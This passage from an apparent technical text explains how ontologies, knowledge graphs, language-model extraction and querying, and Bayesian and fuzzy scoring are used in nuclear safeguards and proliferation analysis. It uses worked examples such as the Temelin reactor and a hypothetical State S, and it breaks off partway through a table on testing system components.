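The nuclear experts also gave collections of documents to the knowledge engineers, who write ontologies, and expected an ontology in return. The engineers needed the experts to explain how the concepts in those documents fit together. Programs could extract frequent terms, but arranging them consistently still took a great deal of human work.

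### Inside the Nuclear Fuel Cycle Reasoner

The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), one of the participants, went on to build a prototype for an imagined IAEA analyst. Hohimer, Gastelum and colleagues (2013), in *Nuclear Fuel Cycle Reasoner*, describe four main parts:

- **The ontology** covers the major steps of the fuel cycle broadly. The plan was to add a detailed treatment of one step as an example.
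- **Reference facts** are background information, such as the IAEA's list of power reactors, that the software can look up when it needs them.
- **Working memory** is the knowledge graph for the case in hand, where the analyst enters facts and the software adds inferences.
- **Reasoning agents** are small reasoners, each responsible for one kind of thing, such as power reactors.

An agent subscribes to certain kinds of fact. When such a fact enters working memory, the agent receives a copy, looks up any relevant reference facts, applies its rules and publishes its conclusions to working memory as new facts. Another agent may subscribe to these and draw further conclusions. The agents therefore form a hierarchy, with raw data at the bottom and more abstract interpretations at the top.

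The laboratory wrote the ontology in the Web Ontology Language (OWL), a widely used standard. OWL makes it easy to infer that a thing also belongs to another category, but the developers found it poor at inferring that a new thing exists. They therefore added two types of inference. *CHAMPION* (Hohimer, Greitzer and colleagues, 2011), an earlier paper on the underlying framework, explains both using vehicles as examples.

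An agent can infer a whole from its parts. If it finds the necessary wheels and handlebars, for example, it adds a motorcycle to the graph. The nuclear equivalent might be to add an enrichment plant after finding cascades, a feed system and a suitable power supply. The agent needs evidence that the parts belong together, because wheels and handlebars found in the same city may come from different vehicles. The framework therefore requires a "binning property", a shared identifier such as a car's chassis number. For a suspected plant this might be an address or a final customer, but choosing one is difficult. If the agent accepts parts that went to the same country, it can infer a nonexistent plant from the purchases of three innocent firms. If it requires a single buyer, a state can avoid detection by using several front companies.

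An agent can infer a cause from a trace. When it finds a traffic ticket, for example, it adds the vehicle that must have received it. A particle of enriched uranium similarly implies that someone enriched uranium, though not necessarily in the building where inspectors found it. The 2011 paper notes that the ticketed vehicle may since have been destroyed, so the inference is less certain than the ticket. Uncertainty tends to grow at each higher level of the hierarchy, but standard OWL cannot express degrees of belief. An inferred plant therefore looks as certain as a recorded one unless the builder labels it as inferred.

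### The Temelin example

The report includes the script of a demonstration about the Czech Republic, which mines uranium and runs nuclear power plants but does not have the whole fuel cycle. It proceeds as follows:

1. The software loads reference facts from two open IAEA databases, one of power reactors and one of other fuel-cycle plants. They list six Czech reactors.
2. The analyst enters one of them, Temelin 1, into working memory.
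3. The agents infer that Temelin 1 is a power reactor and therefore generates electricity. It follows that it burns nuclear fuel.
4. The analyst opens the list of Czech fuel fabrication plants, which make finished fuel for reactors, and finds none.
5. She concludes that the fuel comes from abroad.
6. She knows that the country has trade agreements with Russia, so she searches the reference facts for Russian plants that could have made this fuel. She finds two.
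7. She enters a Russian plant as part of the Czech fuel cycle.
8. The software reasons from this addition and shows the next gap, which is that the Czech Republic has no enrichment plant either.

The analyst leaves the easy inferences to the software but makes the risky one herself, from an empty list in the fifth step. She also adds, from her own knowledge, that Russia fabricates the fuel. The presenter acknowledged this, saying "let's just go ahead by saying that Russia provides the fuel fabrication services", and added that a real IAEA analyst could check the states' declarations. But once the Russian plant is in working memory, the agents use it like any other fact.

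The fact that a plant *could* have made the fuel is only weak evidence that it did. The American company Westinghouse supplied Temelin's fuel for roughly the first decade of the plant's operation. If the analyst had run the same search of Russian plants in 2005, they would have reached the wrong answer with the same confidence.

### Open and closed worlds

The fifth step depends on what an empty list means. Under the closed-world assumption, anything that the system cannot derive from its records is false. Under the open-world assumption, it is merely unknown. Let *K* stand for the ontology together with all recorded facts, and *p* for some statement, such as "the Czech Republic has a fuel fabrication plant". The two assumptions differ in what they require before a reasoner may add ¬*p*, "not *p*":

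- Closed world: add ¬*p* if *K* does not imply *p*.
- Open world: add ¬*p* only if *K* implies ¬*p*.

A list describes a closed world if anything missing from it can be taken not to exist. A railway timetable does this, so a traveller who sees no noon train listed can conclude that there isn't one. A list of a country's nuclear plants can be read the same way only if somebody has established that it is complete.

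OWL uses the open-world assumption, so an OWL reasoner could not have reached the analyst's conclusion from the empty list. It could have gone only as far as this, for any reactor *r*:

burns_fuel(*r*) → fuel_made_at_home(*r*) ∨ fuel_made_abroad(*r*)

The software can rule out the first alternative only if the absence of a domestic plant is recorded as a fact. The analyst assumed this herself, which was reasonable for the Czech Republic because the country is under safeguards and a secret fuel factory there is very unlikely.

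Suppose that State S has one declared reactor and a secret fuel fabrication plant. The plant matters because State S could irradiate fuel that inspectors haven't counted and obtain plutonium that they haven't counted either. The plant is missing from the databases because State S has hidden it. The analyst sees an empty list, concludes that State S imports its fuel, finds a foreign factory that could have made it and enters that factory as the supplier. The better State S hides the plant, the easier this mistake is to make. The software then moves on to enrichment, and nobody has a reason to look for the plant because the graph now contains an innocent explanation for the fuel.

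A safer rule would leave the question open, reporting that State S burns fuel, has no declared fabrication plant, and gets its fuel from an unconfirmed source. Possible sources include imports, old stock, a known plant that the database omits, and an undeclared plant. An export record from the supplier, or a delivery that inspectors verified, would be positive evidence of imports. Builders can still treat selected lists as complete. If the IAEA holds all of a state's declarations, a plant missing from them is undeclared, although the state may not have been obliged to report it.

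The closed-world assumption can also cause false accusations. An outsider's database holds only a few declarations. If software treats every building missing from that database as undeclared, it will falsely report undeclared plants around the world. The rule about Building B avoids this only if someone has checked the declarations and recorded the result.

Analysts may also need to withdraw a conclusion drawn from the absence of a record. If a satellite company photographs the fabrication plant in State S, a system that recalculates its closed-world inferences will drop the conclusion that all the fuel is imported, but a system in which the analyst typed "supplied from abroad" will keep it. The second system will not detect a contradiction, because a state can make some of its fuel and import the rest. The record should therefore include the basis for the conclusion, in this case that the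 databases listed no fabrication plant on a given date.

### One reactor becomes two

The report on the reasoner also gives an example in which an analyst enters one reactor and working memory holds two after the agents have finished. The second is apparently the first under a more specific description, since one of the report's diagrams shows the agent for power reactors taking in an individual reactor and adding a new individual, a power reactor. The 2011 paper instead described this sort of inference as adding a further kind to a thing already in the graph, which would have left one reactor. Hohimer and colleagues present the two reactors as the normal result of reasoning and do not discuss how this affects a count of reactors.

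OWL allows the duplicate because two names can refer to one thing unless the ontology rules that out, so a reasoner will not infer that there are two different reactors. But analysts query the graph in SPARQL, a language for finding and counting matching entries, and a simple count will return two. If all six Czech reactors were duplicated in the same way, the count would be twelve.

The error affects anything calculated from the count. A large power reactor needs roughly 20 tonnes of new fuel a year. If the graph lists the reactor twice, the country appears to need 40 tonnes, and an extra 20 tonnes that should raise questions would look like normal supply. Duplicate company entries cause a similar problem, because one firm's purchases can look like independent evidence from two buyers.

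The usual remedy is a key, an identifier that only one real thing can have, and a rule that entries with the same key describe the same thing. Builders must choose the key carefully. Temelin has two reactors, so a key based on the site's name would merge them and make the reactor count too low.

### Contradictions that no agent can see

An ordinary reasoner stops with an error when it finds a contradiction, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction. Large graphs made from many sources are hard to keep free of contradictions. PNNL's developers dealt with this by giving each agent only a small part of the graph, which also made the calculations manageable. Each agent can check that its own part is consistent, but the whole graph can still be inconsistent even if every part passes.

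Suppose the ontology states that no building is both a medical isotope plant and a uranium enrichment plant. One agent classifies Building B as a medical isotope plant because of a customs record, and another classifies it as an enrichment plant because of a photograph. Neither agent subscribes to the other's conclusion, so neither reports an error, and working memory now contains both classifications. Building B will appear in the results when one analyst searches for enrichment plants and when a colleague searches for medical isotope plants.

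The contradiction is useful here because it shows that two sources disagree about an important building. A developer could keep the small agents and add a separate check of the whole graph, which would send pairs of statements that the ontology forbids to an analyst instead of stopping. That would require knowing which facts each agent had used. The framework had places to store provenance, but in 2011 Hohimer and colleagues had not yet focused on collecting it. They left the ability to return to a consistent earlier state for future research.

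Joining whole ontologies creates the same difficulty on a larger scale. A nuclear ontology is of limited use unless it connects with others that describe companies, cargo and buildings. Dilworth, Giesteira Cotovio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interoperability among Defence and National Security Ontologies*, collected more than 60 public ontologies, none in a category devoted to nuclear work. A matching program compared 1,653 pairs and found no shared concept in 61% of them, though it probably missed shared concepts in some of those pairs.

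The researchers then tried several matching programs on eight promising pairs, and the programs disagreed widely. On one pair, one program proposed 234 matches and another proposed 34. The researchers judged 67% to 94% of the matches that at least two independent programs agreed on to be correct, depending on the pair. They did most of this checking themselves and plan a wider review by experts.

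Correct matches did not guarantee a working combination. Two of the ontologies, STIX and D3FEND, describe cybersecurity threats and defences respectively. When the researchers joined them with hand-checked matches, about 70% of the kinds became unsatisfiable, meaning that nothing could belong to them without a contradiction. One program proposed only 17 matches for this pair, yet these made 68% of the kinds unsatisfiable.

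Three other pairs, all involving a NATO data model, produced no unsatisfiable kinds. This is limited evidence that the matches are right, because the NATO model contains no statements that one kind excludes another, so a match has less to contradict. A builder should run a reasoner over any combined ontology before loading evidence into it, but should not treat the absence of unsatisfiable kinds as proof that the matches are right.

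### Language models that fill the graph

The reasoner's agents could use only facts that someone had put into the right form, but most of what analysts read is prose. PNNL later turned to language models to handle this text. PNNL's *Detecting Nuclear Threats with Artificial Reasoning* (2022) describes an early tool, AJAX, that answers questions about nuclear subjects and retrieves documents as evidence. Newer systems write the facts directly into a graph.

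*Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (Sbodio, Martínez Galindo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses an ontology to extract data from articles on materials for fusion reactors. The software gives a language model a passage of text, the ontology's kinds and relations, and in some versions a few worked examples. The model returns triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Building B, houses, centrifuge cascade". The software puts these in a table beside the original passage so that an expert can check them. Extracting the data from an article takes an expert 30 to 90 minutes and the software a few minutes. The team had to revise the ontology after early trials showed that the first version could not express everything the experts needed without ambiguity.

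*Do LLMs Understand Context?* (2026) sorts the mistakes into four types. The model can connect the right things by the wrong relation, attach the right relation to the wrong thing, add a triple that the text does not support, or leave one out. Any of these can mislead an assessment. For example, "Company X inspected Building B" might become "Company X owns Building B". A missing triple about a fabrication plant leaves the same kind of empty list that misled the analyst of State S.

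An ontology can catch only some of these errors. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) measures conformity to the ontology separately from faithfulness to the source. In its example, a company reports net cash of 27.1 billion kronor, but the extracted triple gives 27.2 billion. The triple conforms to the ontology because the relation is allowed and the value is a valid number, but it is not faithful to the source. A reasoner would also not detect the error if a model changed 440.9 kg of uranium to 409 kg.

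Measured error rates vary widely. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), a study of automated research assistants, 2.4% of 6,014 extracted triples were faulty: 1.48% were not directly stated in the text, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted its meaning, for example by reversing cause and effect. In *From Prompt to Graph* (2026), manufacturing experts accepted only 77.3% of the extracted terms and 79.5% of the relations. Specialist subject matter may explain part of the gap, but the two studies also used different texts and standards of correctness. Neither study's figures include facts that the model failed to extract, and the manufacturing study had no way to measure these.

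The difference matters because an inference usually depends on several facts. The rule about Building B depends on three. If each has a 97.6% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three are right about 93% of the time. At 79.5% each, this falls to about 50%. Splitting the extraction into stages can add errors, because a wrong name from the first stage is passed to the next. *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), which used incident reports from the energy sector, found advantages in extracting whole triples at once for this reason.

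Analysts don't have time to check thousands of triples by hand, but a serious conclusion usually depends on only a few. The system can show those few next to the sentences they came from, so that an analyst can check them before passing the conclusion on. This check doesn't reveal facts that the system failed to extract, which analysts can find only by reading a sample of the documents in full.

### Language models that query the graph

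Few safeguards analysts write SPARQL, so builders also use language models to translate ordinary questions into queries. The results of a 2026 competition in this task show that much depends on the system around the model. *SPARQL-LLM in the TEXT2SPARQL 2026 Challenge* (Smeros, Emonet and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning entry, which its authors built using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that are returned, with 1 as a perfect score. On 50 English questions about DBpedia, a large public graph, the winning system scored 0.72, the runner-up 0.61 and every other entry 0.33 or less.

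The winner scored 0.85 in English on a small company graph with 13 kinds and 30 relations. The score is encouraging because an in-house nuclear graph could resemble this one. However, Smeros and colleagues gave their system 50 questions from the previous year's contest as examples, even though they describe the graph as unknown and undocumented. They also generated practice queries and discarded any that returned no results. That is a reasonable way to filter out faulty queries about a company catalogue, but it would also discard the question about Czech fabrication plants, for which the correct result is an empty list.

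Many errors in generated queries leave no visible sign. In *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026), all 200 generated queries were grammatically valid, but only 79.5% produced the right answer. Figures for newer models can mislead if they count only whether queries run, because a query can run and still retrieve the wrong information. *Achieving Precise Text-To-Cypher Via Grounded Knowledge Graph Data Generation* (2026) reports that, depending on the dataset, 91% to 100% of GPT-5.5's queries and 87% to 100% of Claude Opus 4.7's ran without error.

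Suppose an analyst asks which fuel fabrication plants a country has, and the model writes a query for plants that the country's government *owns*. If a private company owns the only plant, the query runs without error but returns nothing, and the analyst may conclude that the fuel comes from abroad even though the plant is in the graph. A well-designed interface would show her the query in plain words, "plants owned by the government", and report "none on file" instead of "none".

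## Combining the evidence into a probability

Even if every fact a query returns is correct, an analyst still has to decide what the facts indicate together. For example, State S may have bought specialised valves and built a guarded building where, according to a defector, enrichment work takes place. System developers have used four main kinds of calculation to turn such indicators into a judgement. The outputs mean different things, even when each is a number between 0 and 1.

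| Method | Inputs | Calculation | Who sets the weights | What the output means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Facts or levels, such as "high capability" | Add points, or raise a flag when conditions hold | The designers | A rank or a flag |
| Fuzzy logic | Indicators with grades between 0 and 1 | Combine the grades | Experts grade; designers choose how grades combine | How well the evidence fits a description such as "suspicious" |
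| Bayesian network | A base rate and findings | Update probabilities through a diagram of what depends on what | Mostly experts, with data where any exist | The probability of whatever the final box stands for |
| Acquisition path analysis | A state's plants, materials and skills | List and rank the routes to weapons-usable material | Analysts who judge each step | Which routes are open to the state |

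### Points and degrees of truth

A points system is the easiest to build. *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity for Nuclear Proliferation*, a 2011 PNNL report by Coles, Dalton and colleagues, uses one to score treaty barriers to proliferation. A comprehensive safeguards agreement earns 2 points, or 3 with an additional protocol. Ratifying the nuclear test ban treaty adds 1, and belonging to a nuclear-weapon-free zone adds 2.

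The team also needed to weigh a state's motivation against its capability. It rated each from 0 to 2 and used this sum:

*Risk* = 3 × *motivation* + 2 × *capability*

A highly motivated state with no capability scores 6, and a highly capable state with no motivation scores 4. Multiplying the two ratings would have given both states zero. The team preferred addition because it thought either factor could create some risk alone. There were too few proliferators to estimate the weights from data. The team also tried weighting motivation to capability at 3 to 1, found that the risk levels were similar, and chose 3 to 2.

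Such a sum has the advantage that anyone can redo it by hand. But a score of 8 doesn't mean proliferation is twice as likely as at 4, and no score corresponds to "more likely than not". The team used the sum only as a guide when filling in the probabilities of a more elaborate model.

Fuzzy logic represents judgments that experts express in words, such as the IAEA Physical Model's rating of indicators as strong, medium or weak. A statement such as "the purchase is large" can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. Zardecki (1993), in *Fuzzy Risk Analysis for Nuclear Safeguards*, applied the idea at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Maschio (2007), in *A decision-support system for safeguards information analysis*, proposed a system for assessing whether states comply with their safeguards commitments. It treats proliferation indicators as "quanta of information", represents each as a fuzzy set,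 and accounts for the source's reliability and the information's relevance when combining them.

An invented example shows how much the result depends on the method of combining. Suppose a report has a reliability of 0.8 and a relevance of 0.6. A common rule for "and" takes the smaller number, so the report counts as suspicious to degree 0.6. Two more reports also score 0.6. A common rule for "or" takes the largest number, so the three together still score 0.6. Another accepted rule for "or" multiplies the shortfalls, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, and subtracts the product from 1, which gives about 0.94. Taking the largest number keeps copies of one report from raising the score, but it also gives no extra weight to independent reports that agree. Multiplying the shortfalls raises the score by the same amount whether the reports are independent or copies.

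Whichever rule the designer picks, the result measures how closely the evidence fits what experts call suspicious. A degree of 0.94 means a close fit, not a probability of 0.94. For a dual-use item, the most important question is how often honest states produce evidence that fits equally well, and the method does not estimate this.

### Base rates and likelihood ratios

Bayes' theorem, which the Royal Society published in 1763, two years after Thomas Bayes died, does ask that question. It needs two kinds of number. The base rate is how common the thing sought is before any evidence about the particular case is considered. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. For evidence *E* and the hypothesis *H* that State S has an undeclared enrichment programme,

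*LR* = *P*(*E* | *H*) / *P*(*E* | not *H*)

If half of all states with such a programme would buy these valves, and a tenth of states without one would, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. The odds after the evidence equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. With several independent pieces of evidence, one multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio for each.

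All the numbers in this example are invented. Take a base rate, or prior, of 2%, and let each of the three indicators about State S have a likelihood ratio of 5:

1. The prior odds are 0.02 / 0.98, or about 0.0204.
2. The combined ratio is 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.
3. The new odds are 0.0204 × 125, or about 2.55.
4. The probability is 2.55 / (1 + 2.55), or about 72%.

The probability is about 9% after one indicator and 34% after two. People who see "five times more likely" often jump to a probability near 80%, which would be right only if the odds had started even.

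The ratio of 5 applies to the purchase itself, but an analyst usually has only a report of a purchase. Suppose the source reports a real purchase 90% of the time and wrongly reports one 10% of the time when none took place. The chance of getting the report is then 50% if there is a programme and 18% if there isn't, so the ratio falls from 5 to about 2.8. A source's letter grade for reliability has to enter the calculation in a similar way, and someone has to decide what error rate a B stands for.

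If a thorough search finds no valves, the ratio is 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56, which lowers the probability from 2% to about 1.1%. If nobody looked, the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 2%.

### Three reports or one

Multiplying the three ratios is correct only if the indicators are independent of each other both when the programme exists and when it doesn't. Suppose all three trace back to the defector. A satellite analyst called the building suspicious because of his story, and a trade analyst matched the valves to the building for the same reason. Once he had spoken, the second and third reports were bound to appear whether or not he told the truth, so each has a ratio of 1. The combined ratio is therefore 5, and the probability is about 9% rather than 72%.

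Partial dependence lies in between. The correct ratio for a second piece of evidence takes the first as given:

*P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁ and *H*) / *P*(*E*₂ | *E*₁ and not *H*)

Hardly anyone can estimate that precisely. A workable substitute is to group reports by their original source, using the independence field in the evidence record, and assign one ratio to each group. Where independence is unknown, the software should calculate and display two results, one treating the reports as independent and one treating them as dependent.

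Reports from separate sources can also share an innocent explanation. Suppose three customs offices have never been in contact, and one reports the valves, another a vacuum pump and the third a power supply. Each item has a ratio of 5 on its own, because a state with a programme buys it half the time and a tenth of other states buy it. But if that tenth consists of states building chip factories, which need all three items, a state without a programme has a 10% chance of buying the full set. A state with a programme that buys each item independently has a chance of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. The combined ratio is then only 1.25, and the probability of a programme is about 2.5%.

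In this example, the second and third reports should make the analyst less suspicious, because they complete the set of items a chip factory would buy. The analyst couldn't learn this by checking who wrote each report. The model can account for it only if someone has included the chip factory as a possible explanation.

### What Bayesian networks have done with nuclear cases

A Bayesian network is a diagram that can represent competing explanations for the same evidence. Its boxes stand for uncertain things, its arrows show which depend on which, and each box has a table of probabilities. "Chip factory" and "enrichment programme" would each have an arrow to "valves", "pump" and "power supply". When an analyst enters a finding, the software recalculates the probabilities for every other box. If the purchases are already entered, evidence for a chip factory lowers the probability of an enrichment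 programme, because the factory would account for them.

The diagram helps only if its arrows are right. In the version that Coles and colleagues judged the better predictor, thirteen indicators, including long-running rivalry, military disputes and conventional threat, depend only on the box for a state's motivation. One border conflict can produce all three of these, yet the network counts them as separate evidence once motivation is fixed, which builds the three-reports mistake into the model.

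The weights came from three experts at the laboratory, who ranked the thirteen indicators with a set of cards. They disagreed sharply on some indicators. One ranked conventional military threat first, another eighth and the third tenth, and the merged ranking placed it eighth. The team then adjusted the probability tables by trial and error until each indicator's influence roughly matched its rank. A later PNNL model, described in *Probabilistic Model Using Correlates of Sensitive Technologies and Expert Judgement*, can combine expert judgement with historical data, which matters because the factors behind proliferation change over time.

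The 2011 network outputs "proliferation propensity" on five levels from very low to very high. In an exercise with an earlier version, researchers collected evidence from the web about several African countries, and the network gave Nigeria a 35% probability of "very high". The evidence had raised that probability by a factor of 1.76, so it must have started at about 20%, which is what an equal split among five levels gives. An equal split is a strong claim, even though it looks neutral, because it implies that a fifth of countries are on the verge of seeking nuclear weapons, which nobody believes. If the starting probability had been 2%, evidence of the same strength would have raised it to roughly 4%.

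Researchers at Texas A&M University built Bayesian networks that model routes to a weapon instead of motives for seeking one. *Bayesian network analysis of nuclear acquisitions* derives a prior probability for each route from an organisation's motivations and key resources. Mella (2011), in *Pathways Analysis for State Proliferators*, added dual-use items under export control. Elmore's (2014) doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Agent Based Modeling Using Bayesian Framework for Addressing Intelligence Adaptive Nuclear Nonproliferation Analysis*, put such a network inside a simulation called BANE, in which proliferators, suppliers and opponents act in steps of about a month. A proliferator chooses its route by weighing technical success against cost and the risk of detection, and its opponents forget old clues and run short of money.

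BANE's network reports the "technical success" of each route, which is a different thing from the chance that a programme exists. The simulated state is a proliferator by assumption. Elmore tested the network on four historical programmes by switching technologies to "true" at the dates when each country acquired them:

- **France** started a plutonium-producing reactor in 1956, and the network still rated a uranium weapon slightly more likely than a plutonium one. A reprocessing plant in 1958 raised the plutonium route to 21.6%. It reached 100% only when Elmore entered preparations for a nuclear test.
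- **South Africa** appeared to be heading for gas centrifuges, at 78.5%, until he entered the German enrichment technology that it actually used. That method then rose to 77%.
- **Iraq** built a small reprocessing laboratory with Italian help in 1976, and the network's figures for enrichment fell to almost nothing. Iraq went on to spend the 1980s trying to enrich uranium.
- **Sweden** reached 29.8% for a plutonium weapon in the late 1950s and then gave up its programme for political reasons.

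Elmore's conclusion that the network behaved as expected and matched the historical outcomes is generous. France, little more than a year from its first test, scored lower than Sweden, which never built a weapon, so the scores can't be compared between countries as the chance of getting a bomb. The Iraqi result is more worrying for anyone planning inspections. The routes compete in the network, so progress on plutonium lowers the score for enrichment, and a state that pursues both will look less dangerous on enrichment. The Soviet Union, another of Elmore's cases, built both kinds of plant.

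The tests show that the software usually responds to evidence in a sensible direction, but they can't establish that 21.6% was the right probability for France in 1958. Elmore accepts that the network "cannot ever truly be validated", because there are too few historical cases.

### Acquisition path analysis

The IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* describes a structured technical analysis of the plausible paths by which a state could acquire material suitable for a nuclear weapon. This method does not estimate whether the state is cheating. By the end of 2022, the agency had developed state-level safeguards approaches for 133 states with comprehensive agreements.

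A step on such a path can be diverting declared material, misusing a declared plant, or operating an undeclared one. Analysts usually consider a path technically plausible if the state could use it to obtain at least one significant quantity within five years. If State S has one power reactor and no other declared plants, it could divert the reactor's spent fuel to a secret reprocessing plant. It could also irradiate undeclared uranium in the reactor and reprocess it at the same secret plant. A third path is to enrich uranium at an undeclared plant, without using the reactor.

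*Formalizing Acquisition Path Analysis for the IAEA's State-Level Concept* turns this analysis into a three-step calculation. Analysts first model the state's nuclear capabilities as a network. Software then finds and ranks all plausible paths through it. Finally, a strategic assessment sets the state's options, including compliance, against the agency's options for detecting each path.

The ranking depends on judgements about how hard or slow each step would be, and estimates of completion time are very uncertain, so the list of paths is often more useful than their order. In State S, two of the three paths need reprocessing, so looking for signs of reprocessing covers both. The IAEA turns such steps into technical objectives, and *Developing a State-Level Safeguards Approach* explains how the agency prioritizes these objectives and sets performance targets for the inspections that address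 them.

A path's rank can't serve as the probability that a state is following it, because an honest state with a large nuclear industry has many short paths to a weapon, while a dishonest one with hidden plants may appear to have few. The paths can still supply hypotheses for a Bayesian calculation. "State S is secretly reprocessing spent fuel" is a much better hypothesis than "State S is proliferating", because an expert can estimate how often reprocessing would leave a given trace.

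### Screening 180 states

Governments often want to run one system over every country and investigate those it flags. About 180 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two of them have hidden programmes, and that the system detects 90% of hidden programmes and wrongly flags 5% of states without one. That would be extraordinary performance in this field.

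| | Hidden programme | No hidden programme | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 2 | 178 | 180 |
| Flagged, on average | 1.8 | 8.9 | 10.7 |
| Not flagged, on average | 0.2 | 169.1 | 169.3 |

The system raises about nine false alarms for fewer than two true ones, so a flagged state has about a one in six chance of having a programme. A vendor could truthfully advertise "90% detection" and "95% of innocent states cleared", and an official who heard those figures would probably assume a flagged state was guilty. If the misses are independent, the system also has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two programmes.

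The IAEA has recognised for decades that the two error rates should be considered together. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, its expert advisory group made both the detection probability and the false-alarm probability formal detection goals, and proposed values for them in 1977.

Flagging one state in seventeen is still useful if the flagged states are then examined carefully. A second test with the same error rates would leave on average about 1.6 true alarms and 0.4 false ones, but only if its errors were independent of the first test's. Running the same software again on the same trade data would flag the same states. The errors in a different kind of evidence, such as a visit or an environmental sample, are much more likely to be independent.

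### From a probability to an action

The cost threshold from the beginning of this subject, *p* > *A* / (*A* + *M*), assumes that acting prevents all the harm of a missed programme. Few responses do. Let *e* be the fraction of the harm *M* that a response would avert, and *A* the cost of responding when no programme exists. Waiting has an expected cost of *pM*. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*A* + *p*(1 − *e*)*M*. Acting is cheaper when

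*p* > *A* / (*A* + *eM*)

Suppose a missed programme does 100 units of harm and each of two responses would avert half of it. Asking to inspect a building does 2 units of harm if the suspicion is wrong, so the request is justified when the probability of a programme exceeds 2 / 52, or about 4%. Sanctions do 50 units of harm if the suspicion is wrong, so their threshold is 50%. In the worked example, the single report gives a probability of 9%, which would justify requesting access but not imposing sanctions. Treating the copies of the report as independent would appear to justify both.

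Software can do this calculation, but setting the costs is a political choice that officials have to make. If a designer fixes the costs in the code, they will stay in use after the situation they were chosen for has changed. If the screen turns red at 50%, an official will see a great difference between 49% and 51% and none between 51% and 95%.

Analysts can also distort a probability by letting the consequences of an error influence their estimate. An analyst who fears missing a programme may raise a likelihood ratio from 5 to 8 to be safe. If her superiors then apply a low threshold for the same reason, the same concern is counted twice. The analyst should estimate the probability without regard to the consequences, and officials should choose the thresholds, preferably before they see which country the estimate concerns.

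### The objection that the numbers are guesses

A sceptic could object, largely correctly, that the 2% base rate and the ratios of 5 are guesses, and that multiplying guesses produces nothing better. Any count omits undiscovered programmes, so the base rate is uncertain in principle. It also depends on the comparison group, since the rate among all countries since 1945 differs from the rate among countries with a hostile nuclear-armed neighbour. The ratios are no more certain, because nobody has records of how often secret enrichment programmes bought a particular valve, and a state that learns which valve gives it away can buy a different one.

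The usual defence of explicit weights is that an analyst who reads three reports and writes "probably" has also weighed them, but without disclosing the weights. *Process Tracing with Causal Models*, on the use of formal models in case studies, argues that stating background beliefs lets others challenge them and test how much the answer depends on them. It adds that a model forces those beliefs to be consistent with one another. For example, an analyst who accepts a 2% prior and a single likelihood ratio of 5 can't consistently believe that the resulting probability is 60%.

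This answers the charge that numbers are *worse* founded than unstated judgement, but it doesn't show that they are better founded. A thoughtful expert's "probably" may be more reliable than a careless model, and stating the numbers doesn't help if nobody records where they came from. The National Academies committee criticised the scoring frameworks it reviewed for poor or undocumented methods of eliciting expert opinion and for a lack of sensitivity and uncertainty analysis. It suggested borrowing methods from probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use to study reactor accidents, but warned that they apply less well to an adversary who adapts.

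Sensitivity analysis means changing the inputs within a believable range to see how much the answer moves. For State S it might look like this:

| Prior | One report, ratio 5 | Three independent, ratio 2 each | Three independent, ratio 5 each | Three independent, ratio 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2% | 4% | 39% | 83% |
| 2% | 9% | 14% | 72% | 95% |
| 5% | 21% | 30% | 87% | 98% |

The answers range from 2% to 98%, but the table is still useful because it shows the analyst what to investigate next. If the three reports are really one, no prior in the range takes the probability above 21%. If they are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 5, the probability exceeds 50% for any prior above about 0.8%, so she doesn't need to settle whether the prior is 2% or 5%. Her time is better spent finding out where the reports came from and how many innocent states buy the valves.

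The values in the corners of the table apply only if every guess is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely if the errors are unrelated. For a fuller analysis, the team can give each input a range of plausible values, calculate the answer thousands of times with values drawn from those ranges, and report the middle 80% or so of the answers. The reported range will be too narrow if one overconfident expert supplied all the ratios, because that expert's errors will tend to go the same way. It also doesn't account for mistakes in the model's structure, such as a missing chip factory. It is therefore worth asking a second team to draw its own diagram before it sees the first.

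### Wording the result

Readers of an assessment need to know how likely it is that the programme exists and how much confidence to place in that estimate. A fair coin has a 50% chance of heads, and confidence in that figure is high because nobody expects more research to change it. An analyst who knows almost nothing about a building may also put the chance that it is part of the programme at 50%, but confidence in her estimate is low because one photograph could move it to 5% or 95%.

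Ordinary phrases confuse confidence in the evidence with probability. "We have high confidence that State S has a programme" sounds like a probability of 95%, although the writer may have meant that good sources support an estimate of 65%. The American intelligence agencies' analytic standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, defines "likely" as 55 to 80% and forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Both rules are worth copying, and the number should appear beside the word because words alone are too vague.

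If the analyst has good grounds to think the three reports are separate but hasn't confirmed it, she could write:

> State S was likely (about 70%) operating an undeclared enrichment plant in June. Confidence in this estimate is low. It assumes that three reports are independent. If all three come from the same defector, the probability is about 9%. The estimate does not cover whether State S has decided to build a weapon.

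The passage names the activity and the month because "70% likely to be proliferating" could mean many things. It gives "about 70%" instead of 71.8% because the inputs are too rough to justify the extra digits. It also avoids "we cannot rule out a programme", which is true whether the probability is 1% or 60%, but which readers tend to take as a warning.

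## Testing the system when known cases are few

An estimate of "about 70%" for State S is worth acting on only if the system behind it is usually right. There are too few countries where the truth has since come out to check this by running the system on them and counting its errors. Developers have to rely on several weaker tests, starting with tests of the system's parts, for which there are more examples.

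### Testing each part

| Part | A suitable test | What a good score leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Fact extraction | Compare the software's triples with those that two experts draw from the same documents | That the documents are true, or that anyone collected the right ones |
| Entity matching | Check a sample of matches, and look for known pairs that the software failed to match | That a correctly identified company did anything wrong |
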